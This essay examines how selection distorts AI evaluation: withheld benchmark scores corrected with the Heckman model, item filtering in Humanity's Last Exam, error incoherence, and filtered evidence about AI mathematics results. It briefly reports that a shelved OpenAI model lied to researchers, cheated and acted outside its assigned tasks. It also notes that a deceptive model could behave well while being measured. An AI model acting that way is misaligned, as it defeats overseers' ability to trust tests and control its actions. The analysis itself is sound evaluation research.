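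*How We Built This* describes a broader comparison that found an even smaller gap. The project matched developers' scores with independent ones for the same model and benchmark, as of March 2026. In its example, the developer of MiMo-V2-Flash reported 83.7% on GPQA Diamond and the testing firm Artificial Analysis got 83.5%. According to the project, the overall average gap is about this size. But only 15 benchmarks had enough scores from both sources, and large gaps in opposite directions can average out to near zero. The project's own audit listed 27 problems with its methods, including arbitrary cut-offs for outliers.

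Some individual gaps have been much larger. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues mention one from 2023, when Google reported 71.8% for a Gemini model on MMLU and outside researchers got 65.2%, both with five worked examples in the prompt.

Developers often copy rival models' scores from elsewhere, and the copied scores may come from different configurations. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on openly available models. Developers took some or all of the comparison scores from other reports in 22 of them, and reran all the comparison models in one set-up in only eight. Eight of the 40 included any third-party evaluation.

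Anyone who combines public scores inherits these choices. When sources gave different scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept the one from the developer's launch post rather than the one from an independent leaderboard. About half of their scores still came from sources other than the model's developer.

Rerunning benchmarks can test whether published scores are accurate, but it cannot show whether other scores were withheld. If a developer published ten accurate scores and withheld five bad ones, reruns of the ten would match the published figures.

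### The Heckman selection model

To correct for withheld scores, an analyst needs a model of the decision to report a score. The economist James Heckman published the standard one in 1979. Howe (2026), an independent researcher, adapted it to machine learning in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* and tried it on benchmark tables.

The model has two equations. The reporting equation applies to every cell i in the table, full or empty:

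cell i contains a score if vᵢ + uᵢ > 0

Here vᵢ is the part of the decision that recorded facts predict, such as the benchmark's popularity, and uᵢ is everything else. If uᵢ follows a standard normal distribution, the chance of reporting is Φ(vᵢ). The outcome equation describes the score itself, whether or not anyone publishes it:

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ

The expected score f(xᵢ) depends on facts such as the model's results elsewhere and the benchmark's difficulty. The surprise εᵢ is the actual score minus the expected score, and has standard deviation σ.

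The correlation ρ between uᵢ and εᵢ links the two equations. If it is positive, developers tend to publish pleasant surprises and withhold unpleasant ones. If it is zero, the empty cells are missing at random. When both errors are normal, the average published score is

E(yᵢ, given that it is reported) = f(xᵢ) + ρσ φ(vᵢ)/Φ(vᵢ)

The last term is the selection bias. The ratio φ(v)/Φ(v), called the inverse Mills ratio, equals λ for a normal distribution truncated at −v. It is small when nearly everyone reports a benchmark and large when few do.

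Suppose surprises have a standard deviation of 5 points and ρ is 0.6. Published and withheld scores would then differ from the expected score by these amounts on average:

| Chance that developers report the benchmark | Published scores (points) | Withheld scores (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.6 | −5.3 |
| 50% | +2.4 | −2.4 |
| 10% | +5.3 | −0.6 |

Omitting a benchmark is strong evidence of a bad result only if nearly all developers report it. Leaving out MMLU would have been suspicious when most developers still reported it, but leading developers now generally omit it, so a missing score is almost no evidence of a bad result.

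The analyst estimates the model in two steps. The first step fits the reporting equation to all the cells and calculates the inverse Mills ratio for each cell with a published score. The second step regresses the published scores on xᵢ and this ratio. The ratio's coefficient estimates ρσ, and the rest of the regression estimates f, the expected scores without selection.

### Why the model needs an instrument

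The second step is unreliable if the same facts determine both the chance of reporting and the expected score. The ratio is then another function of x, and over the range that matters it is almost a straight line, with values of 1.53, 0.80 and 0.29 when v is −1, 0 and 1. If f is also close to a straight line, the regression can barely separate the two, because only the slight curve in the ratio distinguishes them, and that curve depends on the assumption that the errors are exactly normal.

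An analyst can estimate the selection bias with an instrument, which is a variable that affects whether a score is reported but not the score itself. Page limits might be one. Suppose researchers report a certain benchmark 50% of the time at a conference with a strict limit and 90% of the time elsewhere, and the models at both have the same expected score. If published scores average 1.8 points higher at the strict conference, selection must be the reason. The bias is ρσ times the inverse Mills ratio, which is 0.80 at the strict conference and 0.20 elsewhere, so ρσ is 1.8/0.60, or 3 points. The analyst can then calculate the bias for every other cell.

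Good instruments are hard to find. Howe suggests page limits and benchmark release dates. Page limits work only if conferences with different limits attract equally good models. Release dates seem less promising because newer benchmarks tend to be harder and less likely to have leaked into training data, both of which affect scores directly.

Howe measured what an instrument contributes in a simulation with 2,000 data points, about half of them unobserved, and a correlation of 0.9 between the errors. The intervals were meant to contain 90% of outcomes. With an instrument available, and in the regions where data were most likely to be missing, the two-step Heckman correction's intervals contained 89%, compared with 64% for an uncorrected method. Giving more weight to under-represented data, a common remedy when results are missing at random, lowered coverage to 43%, even though the weights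 used the true probabilities.

Without the instrument, the two-step correction achieved only 40% coverage, and its average error was larger than the standard deviation of the noise. Another version, which estimates both equations at once, still achieved 85% coverage, but only because its intervals had become very wide. Its predictions were also badly biased, and it estimated ρ at 0.14 instead of 0.9.

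### The attempt on Papers with Code

Howe then applied the model to real benchmark tables from Papers with Code, a website that collected results from machine-learning papers until it closed in 2025. For each task, such as recognising images or translating text, Howe took the eight data sets with the most reported results and put their scores on a common scale. Both equations used the data set and the method's performance on the other data sets as their only predictors, so there was no instrument.

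Eight of the 13 fits failed, with the estimate of ρ at its limit of +1 or −1, probably because the data contained too little information to estimate it. Taken literally, these estimates would mean that the unexplained part of the decision to report perfectly predicts the surprise in the score.

The other fits differed even in the direction of the bias. For one pair of image-recognition data sets, ρ was 0.87 ± 0.09, which suggests that authors report unexpectedly good scores. For machine translation, it was −0.90, which would mean that authors prefer to publish unexpectedly bad ones. Howe presents the exercise as a warning about method, not an estimate of selective reporting. The exercise does not establish how large the bias in these tables is, and most of the results come from systems other than today's language models.

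### Models that never appear

Agarwal and Jain looked for public results from 12 organisations whose models the Indian government supports, and found no standard scores for ten of them in the areas they surveyed. They stress that the missing scores are not evidence of poor models, since some organisations may still be developing theirs.

Other models are missing because they failed a test. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026),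 the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions outside its assigned tasks.

Withholding such a model protects users, but it also limits public evidence to the models that passed. Suppose a developer's candidate models misbehave in 10% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between models. The developer releases the half that do best on an internal test, whose results correlate at 0.7 with those of outside evaluators. The evaluators would then find an average rate of 7.8% and a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Both figures would be accurate for the released models but too low for the full range of models that this kind of training produces.

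Selection on safety can also make the public record understate capability. Gangwar reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to improve substantially on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. If it would have set new records, the public scores understate what OpenAI could build in September 2026.

The public knows that GPT-6.1 Astra exists, which is unusual. Outsiders usually cannot count the models that a company tested and dropped, just as they cannot count private trial versions on Chatbot Arena. Heckman's method cannot solve this problem even with a good instrument, because its first step needs a row of data for every model, including the unreleased ones.

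## Random and systematic errors when test questions are selected

Selection also happens inside a benchmark, when its builders decide which questions to keep. They often use existing models' answers to decide, dropping questions that every model gets right, collecting questions that models get wrong, or preferring questions that separate strong models from weak ones. These rules change the average score and can also change how random a model's errors appear, even though the model stays the same.

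### Splitting a model's error in two

Suppose a model answers an item correctly with probability p on each run, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The squared error, (1 − score)², then averages 1 − p over many runs, and it splits into two parts:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

When a test item is scored 0 or 1, a model's mean squared error on it is the sum of its consistent error and its variance between runs. The consistent error is the squared gap between the model's average score and a perfect score. An item that the model always fails has a consistent error of 1 and no variance, while an item that it gets right half the time has 0.25 of each.

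Error incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance. For a set of items, it is

error incoherence = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ)

For a single item, this is p. For a whole test, it is the expected score if someone re-asked the questions the model got wrong on one run.

With one run per item, every observed success rate is 0 or 1, so all error looks consistent. With R runs per item, the observed rates capture on average a fraction 1 − 1/R of the variance between runs, which is half with two runs and 97% with 30.

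### One model, six sets of questions

In a hypothetical test of 100 items, a model always gets 40 right, gets each of another 30 right half the time, and always gets the other 30 wrong. The table shows what happens on new runs if the test's builders keep only some of the items.

| Items kept | Expected number | Score on a new run | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 55% | 17% |
| All except those the model always gets right | 60 | 25% | 17% |
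| Those it failed at least once in four earlier runs | 58 | 24% | 16% |
| Those it failed on one earlier run | 45 | 17% | 10% |
| Those it failed on all of four earlier runs | 32 | 3% | 2% |
| Those it gets right half the time | 30 | 50% | 50% |

On the full test, the 30 unpredictable items contribute 7.5 units of consistent error and 7.5 of variance, and the 30 hopeless ones add 30 units of consistent error. Incoherence is therefore 7.5/45, or 17%. Dropping the items that the model always gets right lowers the score by 30 points but leaves incoherence unchanged, because those items contribute no error.

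If the builders keep only the items that the model failed on one earlier run, they keep all 30 hopeless items and about 15 of the unpredictable ones. Incoherence falls to 10%. When the model is run again, it scores 17% on these questions, all of which it had failed before. The model has not improved; some of its earlier failures happened by chance and did not recur. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of results selected for being extreme to be less extreme the next time.

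Keeping only the unpredictable items, by contrast, raises incoherence to 50%. A reader who saw the last two rows of the table might conclude that one model makes almost purely systematic mistakes and another makes largely random ones.

If a second model were just as good overall but had success rates unrelated to the first model's, it would still score about 55% on the items the first one failed. A test built from one model's failures is therefore biased against that model and others that resemble it.

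### Questions that defeated the models of 2024

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known benchmark of this kind. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote its 2,500 questions. Before submitting a question, a contributor had to test it on leading models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image). A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed and went to expert reviewers.

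Contributors could also revise a question and try again. The instructions encouraged this when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and prizes of up to $5,000 per question gave contributors a reason to keep trying. Each extra try gives a question another chance to pass because the models happened to answer it wrong.

When Phan and colleagues tested the finished benchmark, the four panel models that could read images scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1). They attribute these scores to randomness in the models' answers and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The multiple-choice rule may also account for some of the points, since it could let through questions that a model had already answered correctly. Two models outside the panel, Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 3.0% and 6.6%. The questions were evidently hard for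 that generation of models in general, and not merely ones the panel had missed by chance during filtering.

The same filter can make models look overconfident. All the models in the paper had calibration errors above 70%, meaning that their stated confidence was far above their accuracy. But suppose a model is 90% confident about each of 100 questions, and always gets the same 90 right and the same 10 wrong. Its confidence matches its accuracy across all 100 questions, but on a test made of the 10 failures, it would be 90% confident and never correct. The paper's figures show that the models did not recognise these questions as beyond them, but not how well calibrated the models were on questions in general.

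Scores have since risen far more than regression to the mean could produce. In Agarwal and Jain's 2026 comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored 54 points higher on this benchmark than Sarvam-105B, so its score was at least 54%. The panel that chose the questions is now about two years out of date, so the benchmark no longer selects against the models being tested.

### Wrong answer keys

Keeping only the questions that models fail also favors questions whose official answer is wrong. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter however easy it is. Suppose that 3% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer and all of them pass, while only a fifth of the sound questions do. The flawed questions then make up about 13% of those that remain.

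Human review removes some of these. After two rounds of auditing, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Disagreement does not prove error, because a reviewer may have missed an obscure but decisive paper. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a close review of 99 of the benchmark's physics questions, in which 16 reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

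A question with a wrong answer key looks like a consistent model error, because the model fails it on every run. It also lowers the highest score any model can reach. If every disagreement in the public set reflected a wrong key, a perfect model would score about 85%, and a model that scored 60% would have answered about 71% of the correctly keyed questions correctly.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts audit six physics benchmarks and found incorrect solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in all of them. In each benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol solved more than 90% of the corrected questions at least once in four attempts. But removing bad questions can introduce a new bias if auditors look hardest at questions that models fail. The paper addresses this by noting that the model had often solved the excluded questions correctly, even though the answer key was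 wrong.

### Easy questions that models sometimes miss

Keeping any question with at least one failure is quite different from requiring every model to fail. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used the "at least one failure" rule to build a test of elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They ran each candidate question four times on each of five models and kept it if at least one of the 20 attempts failed. A question that every model gets right 95% of the time would still be kept 64% of the time. The finished test has 136 families of four closely related questions.

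The paper's main measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, or 16 attempts in total. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%, although both got more than 90% of single attempts right. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall, averaged over 18 models, to questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half to questions it failed on only some runs.

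Error incoherence gives a lower figure for the random part. It can be worked out from two rates in the paper: the chance that at least one of four runs succeeds, and the chance that all four do. For one item, the difference between them is

1 − (1 − p)⁴ − p⁴ = p(1 − p) × (4 − 2p(1 − p))

Since p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, the last factor is always between 3.5 and 4. Dividing the difference by 3.75 therefore gives the variance between runs to within about 7%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the two rates are 97.0% and 93.8%, so the variance is about 0.85 points. Its total error is 4.4 points, so its incoherence is about 19%. The same calculation gives about 5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and between 15% and 28% for the other 16 models.

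An evaluation can legitimately score single attempts or require repeated success on the same item. A model that gets an item right 90% of the time has only a 66% chance of getting it right four times in a row, so a measure that requires repeated success gives more weight to occasional errors. A claim that some share of a model's errors is random means little without the measure and the rule used to select the items.

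Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their questions expose blind spots and do not represent everyday use. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after data collection had ended, so those models' own answers could not have directly affected which questions were selected. The human answers did affect the selection. Four people attempted each of 315 candidate questions, and 80.3% of their answers were correct. The team then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with others that failed a quality check. On the remaining 136 questions, 90.8% of the original answers were correct. Even if all 315 questions had been equally hard, the three-out-of-four rule would have raised the figure to about 88%. Four new people answering the 136 questions would probably score lower than 90.8%.

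The team cut the test further for publication. Within each category and difficulty level, it ranked the original questions by how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, then kept the top 20% and their variants. Models rank almost the same on this subset as on the full test (a correlation of 0.97), but their scores or incoherence could still differ.

Whether this kind of trimming makes errors look more random depends on the models used to choose the items. If two models have the same success rate on every item, their results differ only by chance, so the items that separate them are ones with unpredictable outcomes. If one model is much stronger, many of the separating items are ones it always gets right and the weaker model always gets wrong. These items add only consistent error to the weaker model's total.

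### *The Hot Mess of AI*

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of error incoherence. It separates consistent error from variance to investigate whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically.

The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench Verified and a set of questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether a model would resist disconnection. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 attempts were three runs with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance there includes some variation between example sets as well as between runs.

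For SWE-bench, the team applied the squared-error split to the individual software tests that each solution had to pass. For multiple-choice questions, it mainly measured error as the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer. Under this measure, consistent error is the error of the model's average forecast, and variance is how far single runs depart from that average. The Brier score, which uses squared error, gave similar patterns.

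Unlike right-or-wrong marking, these multiple-choice measures count a change from one wrong answer to another as variance. If a model always fails a four-option question and picks each wrong option equally often, its incoherence is zero under right-or-wrong marking and one third under the Brier score. Keeping only failed questions would therefore reduce incoherence less under the Brier score than in the 100-item example.

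In their clearest result, Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them and found that incoherence rose with length on every task. Accuracy also fell with length, so harder questions might explain the pattern. To control for this, they compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about equally accurate.

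Giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped more. With o4-mini on GPQA, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, but the consistent error did not change.

The results on model size were mixed. On the easier MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On the hardest ones, incoherence stayed level or rose with size because consistent error fell faster than variance. This trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 models did not show the rise on hard questions. The team also trained small models of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. The larger models came closer to the minimum, but a larger share of their remaining error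 was variance.

Hägele and colleagues conclude from this, in a blog post, that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like models coherently pursuing goals that nobody trained them to have. They add that models could still coherently pursue badly chosen goals that developers trained them to have.

### Disputes over the word and the cause

Critics objected to the word "incoherence" because it suggests an inability to pursue a goal. The measure is only the share of a model's error that is random, however small the total error. A model that fails each item at random once in 1,000 attempts has an incoherence of 99.9%, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of zero. Consistent errors need not reflect a wrong goal either, since a small model may lack the knowledge to answer correctly. Critics also noted that a deceptive model could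 behave well while being measured, so its test errors would be no evidence of its aims.

The authors accepted part of this criticism. One agreed that the original term had caused confusion, and the paper and blog post now call the measure "error incoherence". The blog post also now describes the relationship between coherence and model size as inconsistent, after critics complained that the original text emphasised the experiments in which larger models were less coherent. The authors still defend the link to safety, arguing that a deceptive model would count as having consistent error because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted, and that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. The first argument does not fully answer the objection, because the consistent error would show up only in tests where the model misbehaved.

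The other main criticism is that longer reasoning may not cause the disagreement. Comparing shorter and longer attempts at the same question controls for its difficulty, but not for its structure. A question may have one answer that a short argument can support and several that a long argument can support. Longer attempts at such a question would disagree more even if lengthy reasoning did not make the model erratic. Hesitation could also cause both the extra length and the varying answers.

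The reasoning-budget experiment is better suited to this issue because the researchers set the budget themselves, and it suggests that allowing more reasoning does not generally make errors more random. *Humanity's First Exam* suggests the same for newer models. Incoherence, calculated from Kelly and colleagues' figures, was lower at the highest reasoning effort than at low effort for 12 of the 15 highest-ranked models, though some of the differences were small. It fell from about 38% to 5% for GPT-6.2 Astra but rose from about 14% to 19% for Gemini 4 Neon. The correlation between long reasoning and random errors is therefore well supported, but the claim that longer reasoning causes these errors is not.

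### What the choice of items does to such comparisons

The effect of item selection is separate from these criticisms. It follows from the arithmetic of the 100-item example, but no experiment has yet measured how much it matters for *The Hot Mess of AI*. It affects comparisons between benchmarks most. If a model's incoherence is 10% on one test and 50% on another, the gap may come from the tasks or from which items the builders kept. Comparisons within a benchmark are safer because the items are the same. However, grouping questions by reasoning length also selects items, and the groups may differ in more than length.

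Wrong answer keys could explain some of the pattern with model size. Hägele and colleagues assume for simplicity that there are none. Suppose that 3 of 100 easy questions have a wrong key and that a small model gets each of the others right 90% of the time. Its incoherence is 69%. A larger model that gets them right 99% of the time has an incoherence of 24%, because most of the errors counted against it come from the three wrong keys. Its mistakes would seem more systematic, although it makes very few real ones. Wrong keys would have less effect on hard questions, where real errors greatly outnumber them.

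Readers can check for both problems if an evaluator publishes every item's success rate over repeated runs, the rule used to select items, and the discarded items. They could then calculate incoherence on the full pool, see how much the filter changed it, and look for wrong answer keys among the items that every strong model fails every time.

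## Famous successes and famous failures

Most people judge how far to trust the model they use from stories about models, not from benchmark tables. They hear, for example, that a model has proved a famous conjecture or that a chatbot has invented a court case. Even if every story is true, the stories cover a tiny part of what models do, and reporters and social media users chose them because they were unusual.

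### Conditioning on the report

GreaterWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. The best-known treatment, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), describes a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says the chance that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the person chose which flips to report.

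| How the speaker chose | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked three flips before looking, and would have reported tails too | 89% |
| Names three heads whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Names every head | 6% |

Under the first rule, each head doubles the odds. Under the second, the report is weak evidence because a coin that favours tails still lands heads at least three times in ten flips 70% of the time. Under the third, the speaker's silence about the other seven flips means they were all tails.

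The general rule is to ask how probable each hypothesis makes the report, instead of how probable it makes the reported event. For two hypotheses A and B,

P(A | report) / P(B | report) = P(A) / P(B) × P(report | A) / P(report | B)

The last ratio depends on both what happened and the selection function. Yudkowsky applies the same rule to the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the game-show host opens another, reveals an empty room and offers a switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two thirds of the time if the host always reveals an empty room, half the time if the host always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, and never if the host offers the switch only to contestants who picked the prize.

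Readers can also learn from where a list of examples ends. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky describes listening to a one-sided speaker who knows many facts. The listener should become more confident in the speaker's conclusion with each good point, then much less confident when the speaker stops, because the listener then learns that there are no more. Likewise, a company that announces ten solved problems has probably not solved fifty, unless it is holding some back.

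Filtered evidence should still be considered. Yudkowsky warns against using the filter as an excuse to dismiss inconvenient arguments, since a fact is still true even if someone selected it. Hearing from both sides also helps, and courts rely on this. It helps less with the reliability of language models, because enthusiasts collect successes and sceptics collect failures, and neither group has much reason to mention an ordinary correct answer.

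The hard part is knowing how the evidence was filtered. In the same discussion, the economist Robin Hanson asked which filters are typical in each area of life, such as among doctors, lawyers and teachers. Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* also describes a mathematical difficulty with the Bayesian treatment itself.

### Ten million uses a day

Suppose people use a model 10 million times a day, and its rate of serious errors is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. It then makes either 1,000 or 100 serious errors a day. If each has a 5% chance of becoming public, the expected number of public failures is 50 or 5. The chance of at least one is

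1 − e⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 100%, or 1 − e⁻⁵ ≈ 99.3%

A reader who thought the two rates equally likely, and then learned that a public failure had occurred that day, should raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 50.2%.

The number of public failures is much more informative if the reader knows that 5% of failures become public. Twenty or more in a day then favour the higher error rate, and fewer favour the lower. Without knowing the publicity rate, the reader cannot infer the error rate from news reports alone, because five public failures a day fit an error rate of 1 in 100,000 with 5% publicity exactly as well as a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 0.5% publicity.

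A count with a known denominator avoids this problem. Suppose an auditor draws 100,000 uses at random, just 1% of a day's traffic, and checks every one. The auditor would expect to find 10 serious errors at the higher rate and 1 at the lower. Choosing the higher rate after finding four or more, and the lower rate otherwise, will be wrong at most 2% of the time.

A single public case can also be strong evidence if one hypothesis makes such a case very unlikely. Suppose the model deletes a customer's files without permission either once in 10 million uses or once in 10 billion. If 5% of cases again become public, we would expect about 18 public cases in a year at the first rate and about 0.02 at the second. The probability of at least one public case is nearly 100% at the first rate and 1.8% at the second, so learning that one has occurred multiplies the odds in favour of the first rate by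 about 55.

Successes work the same way. A famous success can settle whether a model is capable of something, but it is poor evidence of how often the model succeeds. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, on 20 November 2026 with the help of internal Claude models. The proof refuted the belief that AI could not contribute to a result of that rank, however many other problems the same models had failed to solve. In the same sense, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes earlier autonomous results, such as the one on the unit distance problem in geometry, as an "existence proof".

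### Solved problems and attempted problems

Mathematics is a good field for studying this selection effect because many successes are easy to identify and companies have begun to publish how many problems they tried.

For much of 2026, failures went unreported. By early September, a rumour was circulating that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten solutions it had announced. theHigherGeometer (2026), who repeated the rumour, put the success rate at about 2% and said this sounded a lot less shiny than the announcement. The figure is hearsay, but readers could not rule it out from the ten solutions alone, since a model could have produced them by trying twelve problems or 500.

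The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) observed that no clear boundary separates the problems AI can solve from those it cannot, partly because the technology changes so quickly. The "refusal of AI companies to disclose their negative results" makes this worse, because mathematicians cannot tell which problems still require human mathematicians.

Later that month, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), based on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. It recommends that a company releasing many results at once also publish how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve. Comparable difficulty matters because a company could otherwise lower its success rate by adding hopeless problems or raise it by adding trivial ones.

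OpenAI made its next large release on 6 October and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on these recommendations. It published statistics on the number of problems attempted and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the release in *On mass-produced math*. The model had produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems, and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider normal for research at this level.

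OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. Both rates could be correct, since they may refer to different sets of problems. But a reader who took 45% as the model's general success rate on open problems would have expected about 1,800 results from the 4,000 attempts.

Even when the number of attempts is published, the attempts may not be comparable. The average result in the release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. One of the most important results was a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of primes, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, OpenAI said that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and they infer that it needed far more computing. The 9% therefore does not measure how often a three-hour attempt succeeds.

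At least some news reports included the total number of attempts once it was public. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) gave the figure of 4,000 just under its headline, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gave it in the summary. Two articles do not show what the press usually does, but they suggest that companies are responsible for part of the selection in what gets reported.

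### Fixing the list first

Another remedy is to choose the problems before anyone knows which ones AI will solve. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, maintains a public list of them. A Google DeepMind team tested its agents on this list. The link-collecting site backlist identifies the paper as *AI-driven formal proof search for open Erdős problems*. According to an abstract quoted there, the most capable agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. The Erdős result could accurately be reported as nine solved problems or as a 2.5% success rate.

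A problem listed as open may already have been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on Bloom's list changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier and their status changed only because those solutions were rediscovered. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* explains that AI solutions to scattered Erdős problems were hard to interpret because it was unclear how important the problems were or how hard people had tried to solve them. Epoch AI therefore built its own list of open problems and had mathematicians judge their significance.

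First Proof, a challenge held in February 2026, went further and used questions that were unlikely to be in any model's training data. Mathematicians set ten research-level questions and gave entrants a week. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that models solved more than half, with varying levels of autonomy. The Sociable reports that in the organisers' own tests, AI systems including GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink confidently offered proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct. OpenAI produced its entry over a week, with human experts assisting its in-house models. Announcing the questions in advance prevented anyone from omitting the hard ones, but the result still depended on the configuration, including how much people helped. With only ten questions, the estimate is also imprecise, since two successes are compatible with a true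 rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

The broadest count is djbinder's, from December 2026, which ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), a post on the blog Techno | Phil | oSoph, cites the same analysis as finding that AI was involved in 88 of the 95 problems in the top 300 that were resolved in 2026, while people solved the other seven alone.

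| Set of problems | Number | Resolved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October release, any result | About 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| OpenAI's October release, full solutions | About 4,000 | About 234 | 6% |
| Google DeepMind's agent, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Google DeepMind's agent, number-sequence conjectures | 492 | 44 | 9% |
| First Proof, organisers' own tests | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| djbinder's most-discussed problems, over six months | 100 | 32 | 32% |

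Of the figures in the table, the 32% is the best evidence of how fast mathematics is moving, but it is the least useful for judging a model's reliability because it counts a problem as resolved once anyone succeeds, however many attempts that took. One model's success rate on a single attempt at these problems could be far lower. A list compiled after the results can also favour solved problems if publicity about a solution leads more papers to mention the problem. A ranking based only on papers written before the solutions would avoid this.

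djbinder's list also provides a test of a common belief about AI mathematics, that it succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples. Such a belief could easily come from filtered evidence, since a counterexample may take minutes to check and explain, while few people can follow a 199-page proof. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. With 88 AI results, the standard error of that fifth is about 4 percentage points. The count therefore cannot show that AI relies on counterexamples less than people do, but it rules out the idea that they are most of what AI produces. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer found the same share in OpenAI's release, 78 of 372, although the two counts probably overlap.

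People who repeat a result can again leave out the denominator. The post on Techno | Phil | oSoph also states that people produced just 95 mathematical proofs in the past 26 years, while AI produced more than 500 in a few months. Mathematicians publish thousands of proofs every year, so the first figure can only refer to a short list of well-known problems. Comparing it with a much broader count of AI results greatly exaggerates the change, although djbinder's count shows that the change is very large.

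### Errors without a denominator

Accounts of famous failures usually leave out how many times people used the model without trouble. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander explained why this matters in *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015), on the blog Slate Star Codex. The essay opens with many news stories about cardiologists who committed fraud, harassment and worse, and seems to be building a case against the profession. Alexander then admits that he picked cardiologists more or less at random and knows of no evidence that they behave worse than anyone else.

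The title refers to a fallacy named by Alyssa Vance, in which someone uses a general problem to attack one group. If one person in a thousand is a robber, a country of a billion people has a million robbers. A critic could describe one every ten seconds, twelve hours a day, for more than seven months without showing that the country has more robbers per person than any other. A million examples can be as uninformative as one if nobody compares rates.

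Alexander also gives a case in which news coverage did not match the actual rate. In 2015, a web search found 32,000 news results for "war on cops", and 58% of likely US voters told a pollster that there was a war on police. Yet 2015 was on course to have fewer officers shot dead than any year since 1887 except 2013. The search results were articles, and many articles can describe the same few deaths.

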